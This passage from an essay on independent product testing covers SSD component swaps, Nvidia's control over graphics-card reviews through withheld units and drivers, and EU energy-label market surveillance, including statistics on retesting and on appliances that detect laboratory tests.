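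For most people, then, the new 970 EVO Plus was at least as good as the old one. But Samsung removed the full-cache speeds, which had got worse, from the new data sheet, and few shoppers would notice a 12-character part number. According to TechPowerUp's *Et tu, Samsung?* (2021), a press release would have helped.

### Keeping a verdict up to date

A tester who bought a P2 anonymously on launch day would presumably have got a TLC drive like everyone else's, so the good results would have been accurate for the drives then on sale. Crucial's later change made the verdict wrong for subsequent buyers, and would have done so whether the tester had bought or borrowed the original drive.

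Tests of Adata's SX8200 Pro suggest that asking the maker for a current unit is a poor substitute for buying the product again. The drive Adata sent was only moderately slower than the launch sample, while the one bought from a shop was much slower. With one drive of each kind, the difference could be chance, but only the purchase showed how much slower a drive on sale could be.

Suppose a drive sells steadily for two years, and the maker changes its parts at a random moment. If nobody checks, on average half of all buyers will get a drive that differs from the reviewed one. A tester who buys a new unit every six months will find the change after three months on average, by which time an eighth of all buyers will have bought the changed drive without warning. This assumes that the new version replaces the old one in shops at once. If half the stock still has the old parts, each test purchase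 has an even chance of missing the change, and the average delay rises to about nine months, provided the product stays on sale long enough. A drive's parts stay the same after purchase, whereas an AI service can change under the same name even for existing customers.

Testing repeat purchases takes laboratory time away from new products, a problem Rerecich described at Consumer Reports. Testers can save much of that time by publishing the controller, flash and firmware numbers of every unit they test. When they buy another unit, they can check these numbers first and repeat the full tests only if something has changed. The V300, the P2 and the 970 EVO Plus all had new firmware numbers when their parts changed. Firmware can also change when the parts do not, so a new firmware number justifies retesting but does not prove that the parts changed.

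Published numbers also let ordinary buyers, who purchase far more drives than any laboratory could, check their own. Buyers helped uncover the changes at Kingston and Adata. But they learn of a change only after paying, and their measurements need checking, as the dispute over the Reddit user's results showed. A slow drive may also be counterfeit. In *Fake Samsung 990 Pro SSDs are becoming harder to detect*, Sims describes a fake that Windows and a common diagnostic program identified as genuine, although it never copied files faster than 20 MB/s. A tester who buys a slow drive from a shop therefore has to rule out counterfeiting before blaming the maker.

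A new model name when a drive's parts change would warn people before they buy. PCWorld asked makers about their policies and found that they differ widely. OWC and Fledging said they change model numbers when the parts change, while Sabrent and SK Hynix said they keep the parts the same. Silicon Power admitted to changing parts but promised that its drives would still perform as advertised. Samsung and Kingston would not comment.

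In June 2021 Western Digital replaced the flash in its Blue SN550 and updated the data sheet, but kept the name. Tom's Hardware (2021) reports that the Chinese site Expreview bought one of the new drives and found that it wrote at 390 MB/s once the cache was full. Tom's Hardware had measured about 880 MB/s on the original. Blocks and Files (2021) gives 610 MB/s for the original and says that the new flash was QLC, but Tom's Hardware identified only a new part number. After the substitution became public, Western Digital promised a new model number whenever a change affects "any related published specifications". Crucial could have made the same promise and still switched the P2 to QLC under the old name, because, according to Crucial, the published specification remained true.

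Specifications would protect buyers better if they set binding minimums. For example, a maker could promise that a half-full drive will write at no less than 400 MB/s once its cache is full. The maker could then change suppliers, but could not use flash that writes at 40 MB/s. This would suit buyers, who mostly care about a drive's speed and lifespan rather than who made its chips. Makers can also commit to using the same parts, though this costs more. They usually do so for drives sold to data centres, where a failure can cost the customer millions of dollars.

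Makers choose their own minimum speeds, which limits how much those minimums protect buyers. Crucial's rating of 940 MB/s was low enough for the QLC drive to meet, and reviewers still published the much higher speeds of the TLC version. If reviewers ranked drives by guaranteed speed and printed their own measurements alongside, makers would have a reason to guarantee higher speeds. Someone would still have to buy drives months after launch to check that they met the guarantee.

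## Nvidia, Hardware Unboxed and the withdrawal of review units

Tom's Hardware criticised Adata and Crucial for changing the parts in their drives, though it relies on companies like them for products to review. A maker that dislikes such coverage can stop sending products, as Ferrari did with Chris Harris. In December 2020 Nvidia, which dominates the market for graphics cards, stopped sending review units to the YouTube channel Hardware Unboxed and explained why in writing.

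### The message of December 2020

Steve Walton, who runs Hardware Unboxed with a colleague, had been reviewing Nvidia's cards for 20 years. *The ugly side of Nvidia* (Lal and Franco, 2020), the fullest account of the dispute, appeared on TechSpot, a site that publishes written versions of the channel's reviews. It takes Walton's side but quotes Nvidia's email.

The dispute was about two ways of drawing a game's graphics. Most games use rasterisation, which quickly turns three-dimensional shapes into pixels. Ray tracing simulates how light travels, which makes reflections and shadows more realistic but takes much more computation. Bryan Del Rizzo, a senior public relations manager at Nvidia, wrote that the company was "all-in for ray tracing". He complained that Hardware Unboxed judged cards only on rasterisation, largely discounted Nvidia's other technologies, and did not see things as gamers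 and the rest of the industry did.

Nvidia would therefore stop sending the channel its Founders Edition cards, which it sells under its own name, but would reconsider if the channel's "editorial direction" changed. Walton could still have asked MSI or Asus for their versions of the cards.

Hardware Unboxed published the gist of the email on 11 December. Linus Sebastian, who runs the much larger channel Linus Tech Tips, attacked Nvidia on his show. Gamers Nexus, another hardware channel, pointed out that viewers would now suspect that any reviewer who covered ray tracing had given in to Nvidia. On 12 December Nvidia apologised to Walton by email and withdrew the ban.

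Lal and Franco defend the channel's choice by saying that 99% of the games on Steam, the main shop for PC games, used only rasterisation. That figure counts old and obscure games equally with new and popular ones, so it understates how much ray tracing mattered to someone buying an expensive card to keep for years. Nvidia had a reasonable case that reviewers should give the feature more weight. Companies make similar arguments on Stiftung Warentest's expert boards, but the foundation buys its own samples, so a company that loses the argument cannot withhold its next product from testing.

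The quick reversal shows that a threat against a popular channel can backfire. Lal and Franco doubt that Nvidia would have backed down without the support of people as influential as Sebastian. They add that companies have treated other outlets similarly, often by not answering them, though they name none. A small site that stops getting replies has no email to publish and may never learn why the company stopped answering.

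### The GeForce RTX 5060 and its driver

In May 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5060, a $299 card in what it calls its most popular range. This time many reviewers had the card but could not test it, because Nvidia withheld the driver. TweakTown's *Gamer Nexus and Hardware Unboxed say NVIDIA is 'paying'* (2025) was written by a reviewer who had had an RTX 5060 for over a week but could not run it properly.

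Reviewers normally get a driver one or two weeks before a card goes on sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5060 is up to 25% faster than RTX 4060*. Nvidia released the RTX 5060 driver to everybody on 19 May, the day the card went on sale (Burnes, 2025, *GeForce RTX 5060 Game Ready Driver Released*). Many reviewers were then in Taipei for the Computex trade fair, away from their test equipment. TechSpot named five outlets that had said they would not get the driver early: itself, Hardware Unboxed, Hardwareluxx, PC Games Hardware and Igor's Lab.

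DriversCloud's *Questions surrounding GeForce RTX 5060 tests* counted five other sites that did get one, including GameStar in Germany, JV in France and Tom's Guide in the United States. In return, they published "previews" on Nvidia's terms. GameStar told its readers that it had not been free to choose the games, settings or comparison cards. Heise's *Nvidia significantly influences early tests of the GeForce RTX 5060* and Tom's Hardware reported Nvidia's conditions.

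| What Nvidia specified | Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Avowed, Cyberpunk 2077, Doom: The Dark Ages, Hogwarts Legacy and Marvel Rivals | All five supported Nvidia's newest frame generation, which most games did not |
| Resolution | 1080p | Less strain on the card's 8 GB of memory than at higher resolutions |
| Frame generation | Always on, at the highest level | Multiplied the number of frames the new card displayed |
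| Comparison cards | RTX 3060 and RTX 2060 Super only | Left out the direct predecessor, the RTX 4060, and rival makers' cards |

The terms may have varied between sites, or Nvidia may not have enforced them strictly. The Japanese site ASCII.jp tested only three of the five games and compared the RTX 5060 with the RTX 4060 as well as older cards.

In *Nvidia’s RTX 5060 review debacle should be a wake-up call for gamers*, Sean Hollister (2025) of The Verge recounts asking at a press briefing on 14 May whether there would be any reviews before people could buy the card. Nvidia's Ben Berraondo replied only that units would be available from 19 May. Asked about the driver, he said the company was focused on giving buyers a great first day and that the driver would be available to everyone on the 19th. He did not mention that some sites were getting it sooner.

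Nvidia gave TechSpot and Hardware Unboxed a different reason, according to *Nvidia's RTX 5060 launch and the erosion of independent GPU reviews* (Franco, 2025). The company said the card was not aimed at enthusiasts who read their reviews, so launch-day reviews mattered less. This is a weak excuse, because a buyer spending $299 needs advice at least as much as one spending $1,599. If launch coverage mattered so little, Nvidia also had no reason to arrange previews.

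Gamers Nexus made more serious allegations. According to Notebookcheck, it says Nvidia pressed it for more than six months to include frame-generation results in its reviews, even alongside cards that lacked the feature. When it refused, it says, Nvidia threatened to end its access to two engineers, experts on cooling and latency who had nothing to do with frame generation. Gamers Nexus says it has recordings of the calls and is willing to release them. Nvidia did not answer Hollister's repeated requests for comment. Franco also reports that Nvidia offered Hardware Unboxed money in 2019 for favourable coverage of its image-upscaling technology, DLSS, and that Walton declined, though this claim comes only from the channel's side.

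### What the permitted tests could hide

Frame generation inserts artificial frames between those the card has rendered. At the highest level, called 4x, the card adds three for every rendered frame. If a new card renders 60 frames a second and an old one 40, the new card is 50% faster. With 4x frame generation on the new card alone, a chart could show up to 240 frames a second against 40, or six times as many.

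The real multiplier is smaller because generating frames takes some of the card's time. In the three games ASCII.jp tested, going from one artificial frame per rendered frame to two should have increased the RTX 5060's total frame rate by 50%, but it rose by 38% to 44%. The extra frames make motion look smoother but do not make the game respond faster to the player. A PC Gamer reviewer quoted by Hollister found that the technique produced long delays or ugly errors in the picture when the card rendered too few frames.

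ASCII.jp's tests suggest that an early driver did not by itself make a review misleading. The site used one artificial frame per rendered frame on both the RTX 5060 and the RTX 4060, and Tom's Hardware calculated from the results that the new card was 17%, 25% and 16% faster in the three games tested. Hardware Unboxed later found it 20% faster on average across 18 games. Three games are too few to read much into the close match, but using the same setting on both cards did produce a plausible result.

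Nvidia had promised that the RTX 5060 would be 20% to 25% faster than the RTX 4060 without frame generation, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia RTX 5060 review live*. The average gain was only slightly lower, although Hardware Unboxed measured as little as 8% in one game. Comparisons with competing cards would have been more useful, but they were missing at launch. Later reviews found that the RTX 5060 often failed to beat Nvidia's much older RTX 3060 Ti, and that Intel's $250 B580 sometimes beat it. An RTX 3060 Ti owner who read those reviews might have decided not to upgrade.

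### Why a threat need not be carried out

Reviews tend to draw most of their readers around launch, when people are deciding whether to buy. Suppose interest in a new card halves every three days. A review published *L* days late then reaches this share of the audience it could have had at launch:

$$2^{-L/3}$$

A review would earn 63% of its launch-day revenue if published two days late and 31% if published five days late. If a launch-day review would have earned $3,000, a five-day delay would cost about $2,050, almost seven times the price of an RTX 5060. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a reviewer who buys the card still depends on Nvidia for early access, which is worth more than the card.

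The loss also recurs with every launch, so a reviewer who covers ten launches a year would lose about $20,000 a year by being five days late to each. Even a 5% risk of losing a year's access would have an expected cost of $1,000, which could easily outweigh the benefit of one harsh paragraph. The reviewer can work this out without hearing from Nvidia, and readers can't see what the reviewer left out. An AI evaluator who depends on developer-provided access has a similar incentive.

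Some reviewers resist this incentive, because a reputation for independence also attracts readers. Hardware Unboxed and Gamers Nexus made their disputes public, and Hollister says The Verge largely ignored Nvidia's requests to add frame-generation results to reviews of cards from its rival AMD. Others comply at least partly. TechRadar's *I tested the RTX 5060* (2025) used frame generation in every test and explained that Nvidia had been "quite insistent" about its AI features. The review included criticism of frame generation, but no results with it turned off.

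A maker can also improve its launch coverage by inviting the reviewers most likely to favour its card. Suppose ten reviewers would honestly give a card scores with a standard deviation of one point. If the maker could predict the scores perfectly and invited the five most favourable reviewers, their average would be 0.74 points higher than that of all ten. As with a maker choosing its best units, the gain would halve if the predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with the actual scores.

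Choosing reviewers this way also makes it hard to measure how much free products bias reviews. If reviewers who get early units give higher scores than those who buy their own, the free units may have influenced them, or the maker may have picked people who already liked its products. A maker could separate these two effects by choosing recipients at random from a list of willing reviewers. Researchers could also compare the same reviewer's work before and after losing access, but Nvidia's ban on Hardware Unboxed ended too soon for that.

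### Embargoes and missing versions

Manufacturers often require reviewers to accept an embargo, a date before which they may not publish, in exchange for early information or products. Embargoes can help readers because reviewers have less reason to rush when they know nobody else will publish first. When Nvidia released the RTX 5060 driver on the day of sale, reviewers had to choose between testing thoroughly and publishing quickly. PC Gamer posted its results as it got them.

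Manufacturers can also use embargoes to release information in stages. In September 2020 Nvidia let reviewers show photographs of its RTX 3080 but forbade them to take the card apart, switch it on or hint at its speed. TechPowerUp printed these terms in its *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3080 Unboxing & Preview* and promised a performance review for 14 September. This does little harm if the full reviews appear before people can buy the product.

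In October 2026 reviewers of RTX Spark, Nvidia's new chip for Windows laptops, could publish speed tests one day before the first laptops were due on sale. They had to hold back their verdicts on the laptops until the day of sale, according to Windows Central's *RTX Spark laptops reviews drop tomorrow* (2026). This meant leaving out battery life and heat, as Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week* noted. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* (2026) called the arrangement "a bit peculiar", since many buyers care most about battery life. Discussing the chip separately made some sense, because six manufacturers were using it and battery life would differ between their laptops. But anyone who bought a laptop in advance had to order without the laptop reviews.

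Both sites had tested the top version of the chip, which has 6,144 graphics cores, although a version with 5,120 also exists. A maker can go further and supply only the better version. In April 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5060 Ti with either 8 or 16 GB of memory, and reviewers got only the 16 GB card in advance. According to Overclock3D's *Nvidia is actively preventing 8GB RTX 5060 Ti reviews*, Hardware Unboxed claimed that Nvidia had "explicitly prevented" card makers from sending out the 8 GB version. TechSpot (2025) later found that the 8 GB card was often much slower than the 16 GB card.

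Accurate reviews of the 16 GB card could mislead people who bought the cheaper 8 GB version, as can happen when carmakers lend reviewers an expensive trim. On 1 July, the RTX 5050 became the third 8 GB Nvidia card in a row to go on sale without reviews.

The game Cyberpunk 2077 is a more extreme example of supplying only one version. Its developer, CD Projekt, gave reviewers the PC version before the release in December 2020 but no console copies. Favourable reviews of the PC version were of little use to PlayStation 4 owners, because the game ran so badly on older consoles that Sony removed it from its online shop about a week after release.

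### Whether a maker owes anyone a unit

Manufacturers answer these complaints by saying that they need not give products away. Del Rizzo reminded Hardware Unboxed that customers "don't get free GPUs" (graphics cards). Lal, Franco and Hollister all accept that Nvidia may choose whom it supplies. New cards are often scarce, and a company with 50 early units and 500 requests has to refuse most of the requests.

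Scarcity does not explain these disputes well. Del Rizzo complained in his email about the channel's coverage and offered to reconsider if it changed. In 2025 reviewers lacked a driver, which Nvidia could copy at almost no cost, and some of them already had the card. Nvidia may have been reluctant to distribute unfinished software widely, which could explain why only a few sites received the driver, but not why those sites had to leave the RTX 4060 out of their charts.

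A maker with too few units could give them to the reviewers with the largest audiences, or draw lots, and let all of them test as they liked. It would still benefit, because a review unit is a form of advertising as well as a favour to the reviewer. Lal and Franco estimate that thousands of people bought Nvidia's cards after seeing reviews by Hardware Unboxed or TechSpot. They have an interest in a high estimate, but even a few dozen sales would be worth more to Nvidia than one card.

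Nvidia also has a reason to limit its pressure on reviewers. In 2018 it asked journalists to sign a five-year confidentiality agreement covering more than individual products. HardOCP's *NVIDIA Looks to Gag Journalists with Multi-Year Blanket NDAs* criticised the agreement. The site believed that Nvidia had stopped contacting it because of its reporting on an Nvidia partner programme. A commentary on TechPowerUp replied that the agreement could not be an order to write only positive reviews, since that would destroy the credibility of every review published at launch. It also argued that Nvidia needed no such agreement to cut off a publication. The first point is a good argument against crude censorship, but reviews can stay believable even when a manufacturer decides which comparisons appear in them.

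### Disclosure, borrowing and buying

Under the US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, reviewers should disclose that a product was free if readers would not expect this and might trust the review less if they knew. The disclosure alerts readers to a possible bias but gives little indication of its size. A reviewer could truthfully write "Nvidia supplied the card" after choosing the tests freely or after accepting the conditions for the RTX 5060 previews. In its statement, GameStar told readers what Nvidia had decided, which was much more useful.

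Still, a disclosure could not supply the missing comparison with the RTX 4060, and readers who see the chart without the article may miss the explanation too. A site that has to accept such conditions could include blank rows in its charts for the forbidden comparisons, so that anyone who sees the results can also see what was left out.

Reviewers can also borrow from shops or from companies such as Asus, which may lend a card that Nvidia would not. A reviewer with several suppliers has less to fear from any one of them, but those suppliers also depend on Nvidia. If Nvidia did bar them from sending out the 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti, asking another card maker would not have helped. Shops also could not have provided the RTX 5060's driver before launch.

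Manufacturers can't withhold review units from reviewers who buy their own cards, as RTINGS.com does with the products it tests. The German magazine c't and its sister site heise online have gone without early access to GeForce cards for years. Heise explains that they never signed the 2018 agreement, so they test later, using cards they have bought or received from Nvidia's partners. An established publisher that covers many other subjects can wait, but a channel that depends on graphics-card launches may not be able to.

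The cards themselves are a modest expense. An RTX 5060 and a $549 RTX 5070 together cost $848 at list price, far below Denison's estimate for televisions, and a reviewer can keep them for later comparisons or resell them. Anyone who bought an RTX 5060 on 19 May 2025 could also download the driver and start testing at the same time as most reviewers who already had the card. At an ordinary launch, the buyer would have started one or two weeks later.

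Readers can reduce that disadvantage by waiting. Franco advised them not to buy an RTX 5060 until independent reviews appeared, and Hollister noted that many early buyers could still return their cards. If more people waited, early reviews and Nvidia's control over the driver would both matter less. But each buyer who waits risks missing out on a scarce card, while everyone benefits from more independent reviews.

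## European market surveillance of energy labels and ecodesign rules

The public authorities that check energy labels in the European Union can buy a refrigerator in a shop without saying who they are, and they can demand the maker's own test reports. A company that sells refrigerators there can't keep them from the authorities, whereas Nvidia can refuse to send a reviewer a graphics card. The authorities' main difficulty is that they can afford to test only a tiny share of the models on sale.

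### Makers declare and authorities check

EU ecodesign rules set minimum requirements for over 30 groups of products, including a limit on the energy that a refrigerator may use for its size. Fifteen of these groups also have an energy label, which grades most models from A to G. In a 2024 survey, 75% of respondents said the label directly influences which home appliances they buy, according to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026). A manufacturer therefore has a good reason to want a better grade than its product deserves.

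No authority has to approve a refrigerator before it goes on sale. The maker measures the model's energy consumption, or calculates it from the design or from another model's results, and declares the figure. It then supplies the label and registers the model in EPREL, a public database of about two million models. An outside body does have to certify boilers.

National market surveillance authorities check some of these declarations afterwards, under several laws. The Energy Labelling Regulation, (EU) 2017/1369, sets the general duties of makers and shops, such as registering a model and displaying its label. Ecodesign requirements mostly rest on a 2009 directive. The EU adopted a wider ecodesign regulation in 2024, but the European Commission (2026) describes its implementation as at a very early stage, so refrigerators are still covered by rules made under the directive. A separate regulation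 for each product group sets the limits, the test method and the margin of error. Inspectors get their powers from a general law on market surveillance, which applies unless a product's own rules are more specific.

### Buying under a cover identity

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) is the European Union's general law on market surveillance of products. Article 14 lists the powers that every member state must give its authorities, including the power to "acquire product samples, including under a cover identity". An inspector can therefore buy a product anonymously in a shop, as Consumer Reports' secret shoppers do. The authority may then reverse-engineer the sample, taking it apart to find out how it works.

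Article 14 also gives authorities other powers, which no magazine has. Inspectors can enter a company's premises unannounced and demand technical documents. The company must give them access to the software inside a product if they need it to judge whether the product complies. They can also require the company to say which other models share the same technical characteristics. Industry experts give Stiftung Warentest such information in confidence, but an authority can insist on it and act against every version of a faulty product.

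The law allows but does not require cover purchases. An inspector can also take a unit from a warehouse, which may be the only practical way to get a product that few shops stock, such as a home ventilation system. This works well if the inspector picks the unit from a large stock, but the authority may get a golden sample if the supplier picks it.

An authority that finds a violation must order the company to correct it. If the company doesn't, the authority can ban the product or order its withdrawal or recall. The company normally has at least 10 working days to respond before the authority decides. Authorities in other EU countries then presume that the product breaks the rules unless their own investigation shows otherwise, so one test can affect sales across the EU.

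### One unit, then three more

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/2019* (2019) contains the ecodesign rules for refrigerators and freezers. For most of them, the laboratory measures daily consumption in a room at 16 °C and again at 32 °C, and calculates annual consumption in kilowatt-hours (kWh):

$$AE = \frac{365}{L}\cdot\frac{E_{16}+E_{32}}{2} + E_{aux}$$

Here *L* is 0.9 for appliances with only frozen compartments and 1 for all others. *E*<sub>aux</sub> is the energy used by any heater that prevents condensation and adjusts to the surrounding air. A refrigerator that has no such heater and uses 0.198 kWh a day at 16 °C and 0.350 kWh a day at 32 °C has an annual consumption of 100 kWh.

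Suppose the manufacturer declares 100 kWh. The authority first tests one unit, which passes if it uses no more than 110 kWh, 10% above the declared value. If it uses more, the authority must select three more units of the same model or an equivalent one. The model complies if those three average no more than 110 kWh.

| First unit | Three further units | Their mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 kWh | Not needed | | Complies |
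| 114 kWh | 107, 112 and 109 kWh | 109.3 kWh | Complies |
| 114 kWh | 109, 113 and 111 kWh | 111 kWh | Does not comply |

In the second row, the average of all four units is 110.5 kWh, so the model would have failed if the first unit had counted. Leaving that unit out is fair because the authority tests more units only when the first result is high, so including it would bias the average against the maker.

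The procedure still gives makers a lot of protection. Suppose results vary normally around the model's true average μ, with standard deviation σ, because units differ and measurements are imperfect. To fail, the model must exceed the limit twice, and the chance of that is

$$P = \left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{110-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{110-\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{3}}\right)\right]$$

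With a standard deviation of 4 kWh, which is only an illustration, the chances are as follows.

| True average | First unit fails | Mean of the next three fails | Model fails overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kWh | 0.6% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 105 kWh | 11% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 109 kWh | 40% | 33% | 13% |
| 112 kWh | 69% | 81% | 56% |
| 115 kWh | 89% | 98% | 88% |

An accurately declared model is very unlikely to fail by chance, but one that uses 12% more than declared still passes almost half the time. This assumes that the errors are independent. If one laboratory tests all four units and its readings are always slightly high, testing the three additional units does not correct the error.

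### Why makers may not use the tolerance

The 10% tolerance is for the authorities' measurements, and the refrigerator rules forbid manufacturers from using it when they declare values. Without this ban, a manufacturer whose refrigerator used 109 kWh could declare 100 kWh and usually pass. Efficiency under the regulation is calculated by dividing annual consumption by a reference figure for an appliance of that size and type, so declaring 100 kWh instead of 109 would improve the result by about 8%, which could be enough for a better grade. Rivals would then have to understate consumption too or look worse by comparison.

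Inspectors can enforce the ban without a laboratory, because the maker must keep its own measurements in the product's technical documentation. If the maker recorded 109 kWh there but declared 100 kWh, the model fails without further units being tested.

This check depends on the maker's measurements being honest and typical. A maker could measure ten units and file only the lowest result. If units vary with a standard deviation of 3 kWh, the lowest of ten will be about 4.6 kWh below average. A refrigerator model that averaged 104.6 kWh could then have a genuine measurement of 100 kWh in its file, and the authority's own test would hardly ever reveal the difference.

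### What the tests have found

The largest joint campaign of this kind was EEPLIANT3, which the Product Safety Forum of Europe (PROSAFE) coordinated from June 2019 to March 2024. According to PROSAFE's *EEPLIANT3 Publishable Report* (2024), 24 authorities from 20 EU countries and Turkey took part. Accredited laboratories tested 265 models in the six main product groups.

| Product group | Models tested | Failed the first test | Tested again with three units | Failure confirmed |
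|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioners | 47 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Tumble dryers | 30 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Water heaters and storage tanks | 26 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Home ventilation units | 30 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| Light sources | 80 | 62 | None reported | |
| Local space heaters | 52 | 26 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 265 | 143 | 20 | 13 |

On these figures, 54% of the models failed the first test. The European Commission gives 43% for the same campaign, probably because it counted only problems with energy performance. For example, all 30 tumble dryers met the energy efficiency requirements, but 12 failed on other points, such as how damp the laundry was at the end or how much power the machine used when switched off.

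The second round of tests cleared five of the six air conditioners and two of the 14 other models. PROSAFE called the differences between the first and second air conditioner results puzzling. Authorities could order these extra tests when a manufacturer disputed a result, so the undisputed failures were probably more reliable than the 20 that were retested.

The high failure rate for light sources partly reflects poor paperwork. Many manufacturers had not declared the values that the laboratory was supposed to check, so inspectors used the figures published on labels and information sheets. When PROSAFE also counted models with missing values, or with declared values that broke the ecodesign limits, the number of failures rose from 62 to 71 out of 80.

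In a separate trial, EEPLIANT3 tested 21 other models. All five wine storage appliances failed the first test, as did two of six washing machines and four of ten televisions.

The European Court of Auditors called non-compliance by manufacturers and retailers a significant issue in *EU ecodesign and energy labels improving energy efficiency, say Auditors* (2020). According to EU Reporter, the auditors found that laboratories still tested fairly few models.

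Later results for air conditioners were somewhat better. In the European Commission's *Air conditioner tests show good results, and some concerns* (2025), all 14 models tested met the efficiency requirements, but three (21%) did not fully meet the ecodesign and labelling rules. In the earlier EEPLIANT3 campaign, 26% of air conditioners failed their first test, and none was found to break the ecodesign limits. With only 14 models in the later tests, the difference in failure rates could be due to chance.

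The successor, EEPLIANT4, brings together 28 organisations from 22 countries and runs until April 2029. When its first newsletter came out in December 2025, the project was about to start its main work and planned to test over 300 products, including refrigerators, tyres and electronic displays (EEPLIANT4, 2025). Authorities planned to check the documents of 120 vacuum cleaner models and test 35 in laboratories by the end of 2026.

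### Shops and online marketplaces

Inspectors can check how a shop displays energy labels without buying anything. In EEPLIANT3, they checked 450 online shops and found problems in 438 (97%). The faults ranged from a missing label to one in the wrong colour, so the result is evidence that shops often break the display rules, not that most of their products waste energy. More recent Commission monitoring found that, among the products checked, tumble dryers had the best label display and heating products the worst, according to The Brussels Times' *Energy labels missing from EU retailers’ pages, less efficient products affected*.

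In 2025 the German research institute ibi research had different testers order 182 articles, behaving like ordinary consumers, from five online marketplaces: Temu, SHEIN, AliExpress, Banggood and TikTok Shop (*Gefährliche Schnäppchen*, 2025). Sellers cancelled the orders for 11 articles. The institute passed 28 selected products to the Bavarian market surveillance authorities, which found defects serious enough to report in eight of them (28.6%).

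These purchases were made to test product safety, not energy labels, and focused on goods for children. They still show that an outside buyer can supply an authority with anonymously bought samples. This is particularly useful on marketplaces, where a seller outside the EU may have no warehouse for an inspector to visit.

### How targeting affects the failure rate

Inspectors in EEPLIANT3 looked for products that seemed suspicious or came from groups with a poor record rather than choosing at random, although they also included popular brands and new manufacturers. They checked the documents and sent the laboratory some of the models that failed this check. PROSAFE warns that the results therefore give no statistically valid picture of the market.

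The size of the effect depends on how good inspectors are at spotting bad products. If a share *p* of all models breaks the rules, and inspectors are *k* times as likely to choose one of these as a compliant model, the share of failures in their sample will be

$$q = \frac{kp}{kp+1-p}$$

The Commission once estimated that 10% to 25% of products sold do not comply with EU law, according to EU Reporter. If the true share were 10%, inspectors would have to be about seven times as likely to pick a given non-compliant model as a given compliant one to reach EEPLIANT3's 43% failure rate. If it were 25%, they would have to be a little over twice as likely. Either seems possible for experienced inspectors who have already read the documents, so the EEPLIANT3 result does not contradict the much lower estimate. The comparison is rough because the estimate covers products sold, while EEPLIANT3 counted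 models.

Targeting suspect models lets an authority find bad products at lower cost. At €5,000 per model tested, finding each bad one would cost about €12,000 if 43% of targeted models failed, compared with €50,000 if 10% of a random sample failed. However, targeted tests can't show whether compliance is improving, because the failure rate also rises when inspectors get better at choosing suspect models. Authorities could spend part of their budget on random tests, but they would need many of them. If 15% of all models broke the rules, a random sample of 50 would estimate that share only to within about ten percentage points.

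### Too few tests

A laboratory test typically costs between €1,000 and €10,000 per model, and more for large or complex products, according to the European Commission. The authority may also have to buy the appliance. If a €900 refrigerator fails and the authority has to buy three more to test, the four refrigerators add €3,600. The European Union lets member states charge the company for these costs only if the product breaks the rules. Authorities have to pay for testing compliant products themselves, which gives them another reason to choose products they suspect of breaking the rules.

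PROSAFE found that few suitable laboratories were available for several of the product regulations it studied, so money alone would not solve the problem. In 2024 the Commission set up the first EU testing facility for ecodesign and energy labels to help ease the shortage.

The number of products checked varies widely between countries. In 2024 some inspected 10 to 100 products for compliance with the labelling rules, while Ireland inspected 24,000 and Germany 73,000. Most of these were document checks in shops and online. Between 2017 and the end of 2025, member states recorded 3,147 in-depth inspections, or about 13 per country per year, and some of these involved only documents. Portugal and Romania reported none at all for 2023, and the Commission began infringement proceedings against both in 2025.

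Even if every in-depth inspection had covered a different model, the inspections would have reached only about one in 640 of the models now in EPREL. The fines are also small. For air conditioners and fans, EEPLIANT3 led to 13 fines totalling €46,600, the largest €8,000. Authorities also ordered 13 withdrawals from the market, and a maker has more to fear from those lost sales. But with so little risk of inspection, a dishonest company has little reason to correct its figures.

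By the second round of testing, the supplier may know that its model failed the first. If it provides the three extra units itself, it can measure ten and send the best three. With a standard deviation of 4 kWh between units, those three would average about 4.3 kWh below the model's average, so a refrigerator model that averaged 113 kWh would probably pass. An authority can avoid this by buying the extra units anonymously or by buying all four units at the start. The second option is safer but wastes money on three appliances whenever the first passes.

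Buying later also risks finding that the model is no longer sold. When EEPLIANT3 inspectors checked online shops again, many of the tumble dryers were no longer on sale. The refrigerator rules let the authority test equivalent models instead, and a finding against one model applies to all its equivalents. If there are none, the authority may be unable to complete the test. Some cases against makers of light sources were still open when PROSAFE published its report, months after the campaign had ended. A ruling that late may be of little use against a product that sells for only a year, although the authority can still order a recall.

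In June 2026 the European Commission proposed changes to the labelling law. According to its *Omnibus XII* (2026), the changes are meant to reduce costs for suppliers and retailers while keeping consumers informed. Simpler rules may lead to fewer paperwork mistakes, but they won't provide funding for more laboratory tests.

### Appliances that recognise a test

All these checks are reliable only if an appliance behaves in the laboratory as it does at home. The refrigerator rules therefore ban products designed to detect a test and automatically change their performance to get a better result. If an authority finds such a design, the model and all equivalent models fail, regardless of the energy consumption measured in the test.

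The rules also prohibit software updates from increasing an appliance's consumption, as measured by the original test method, unless the owner explicitly agrees beforehand. Refusing an update must not change the appliance's performance. This addresses part of the problem that Consumer Reports has with connected products, but an authority would have to test the updated appliance to find a violation.

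The diesel emissions scandal prompted researchers to look for similar behaviour in household appliances. Nineteen organisations from eight countries worked on the resulting project, ANTICSS, between 2018 and 2021, as Graulich describes in *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation*. According to ENEA's *Energy*, the organisations examined 18 suspected kinds of circumvention in eight product groups. Oeko-Institut's *More than cheating software* reports that four laboratories tested 24 models, and that six of these showed circumvention or came close to it.

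The standard test cannot reveal this behaviour, because a product that detects the test will do well in it. Graulich (2021) explains that the project therefore needed alternative tests. For example, a laboratory could repeat a refrigerator's measurement at 24 °C, halfway between the two official temperatures. The refrigerator in the earlier example used 0.198 kWh a day at 16 °C and 0.350 kWh at 32 °C, so its consumption at 24 °C should fall between those figures. If it used 0.45 kWh, the laboratory would have good reason to examine its software. A single such result would not prove intent, since an ordinary control system can also behave differently at different temperatures.

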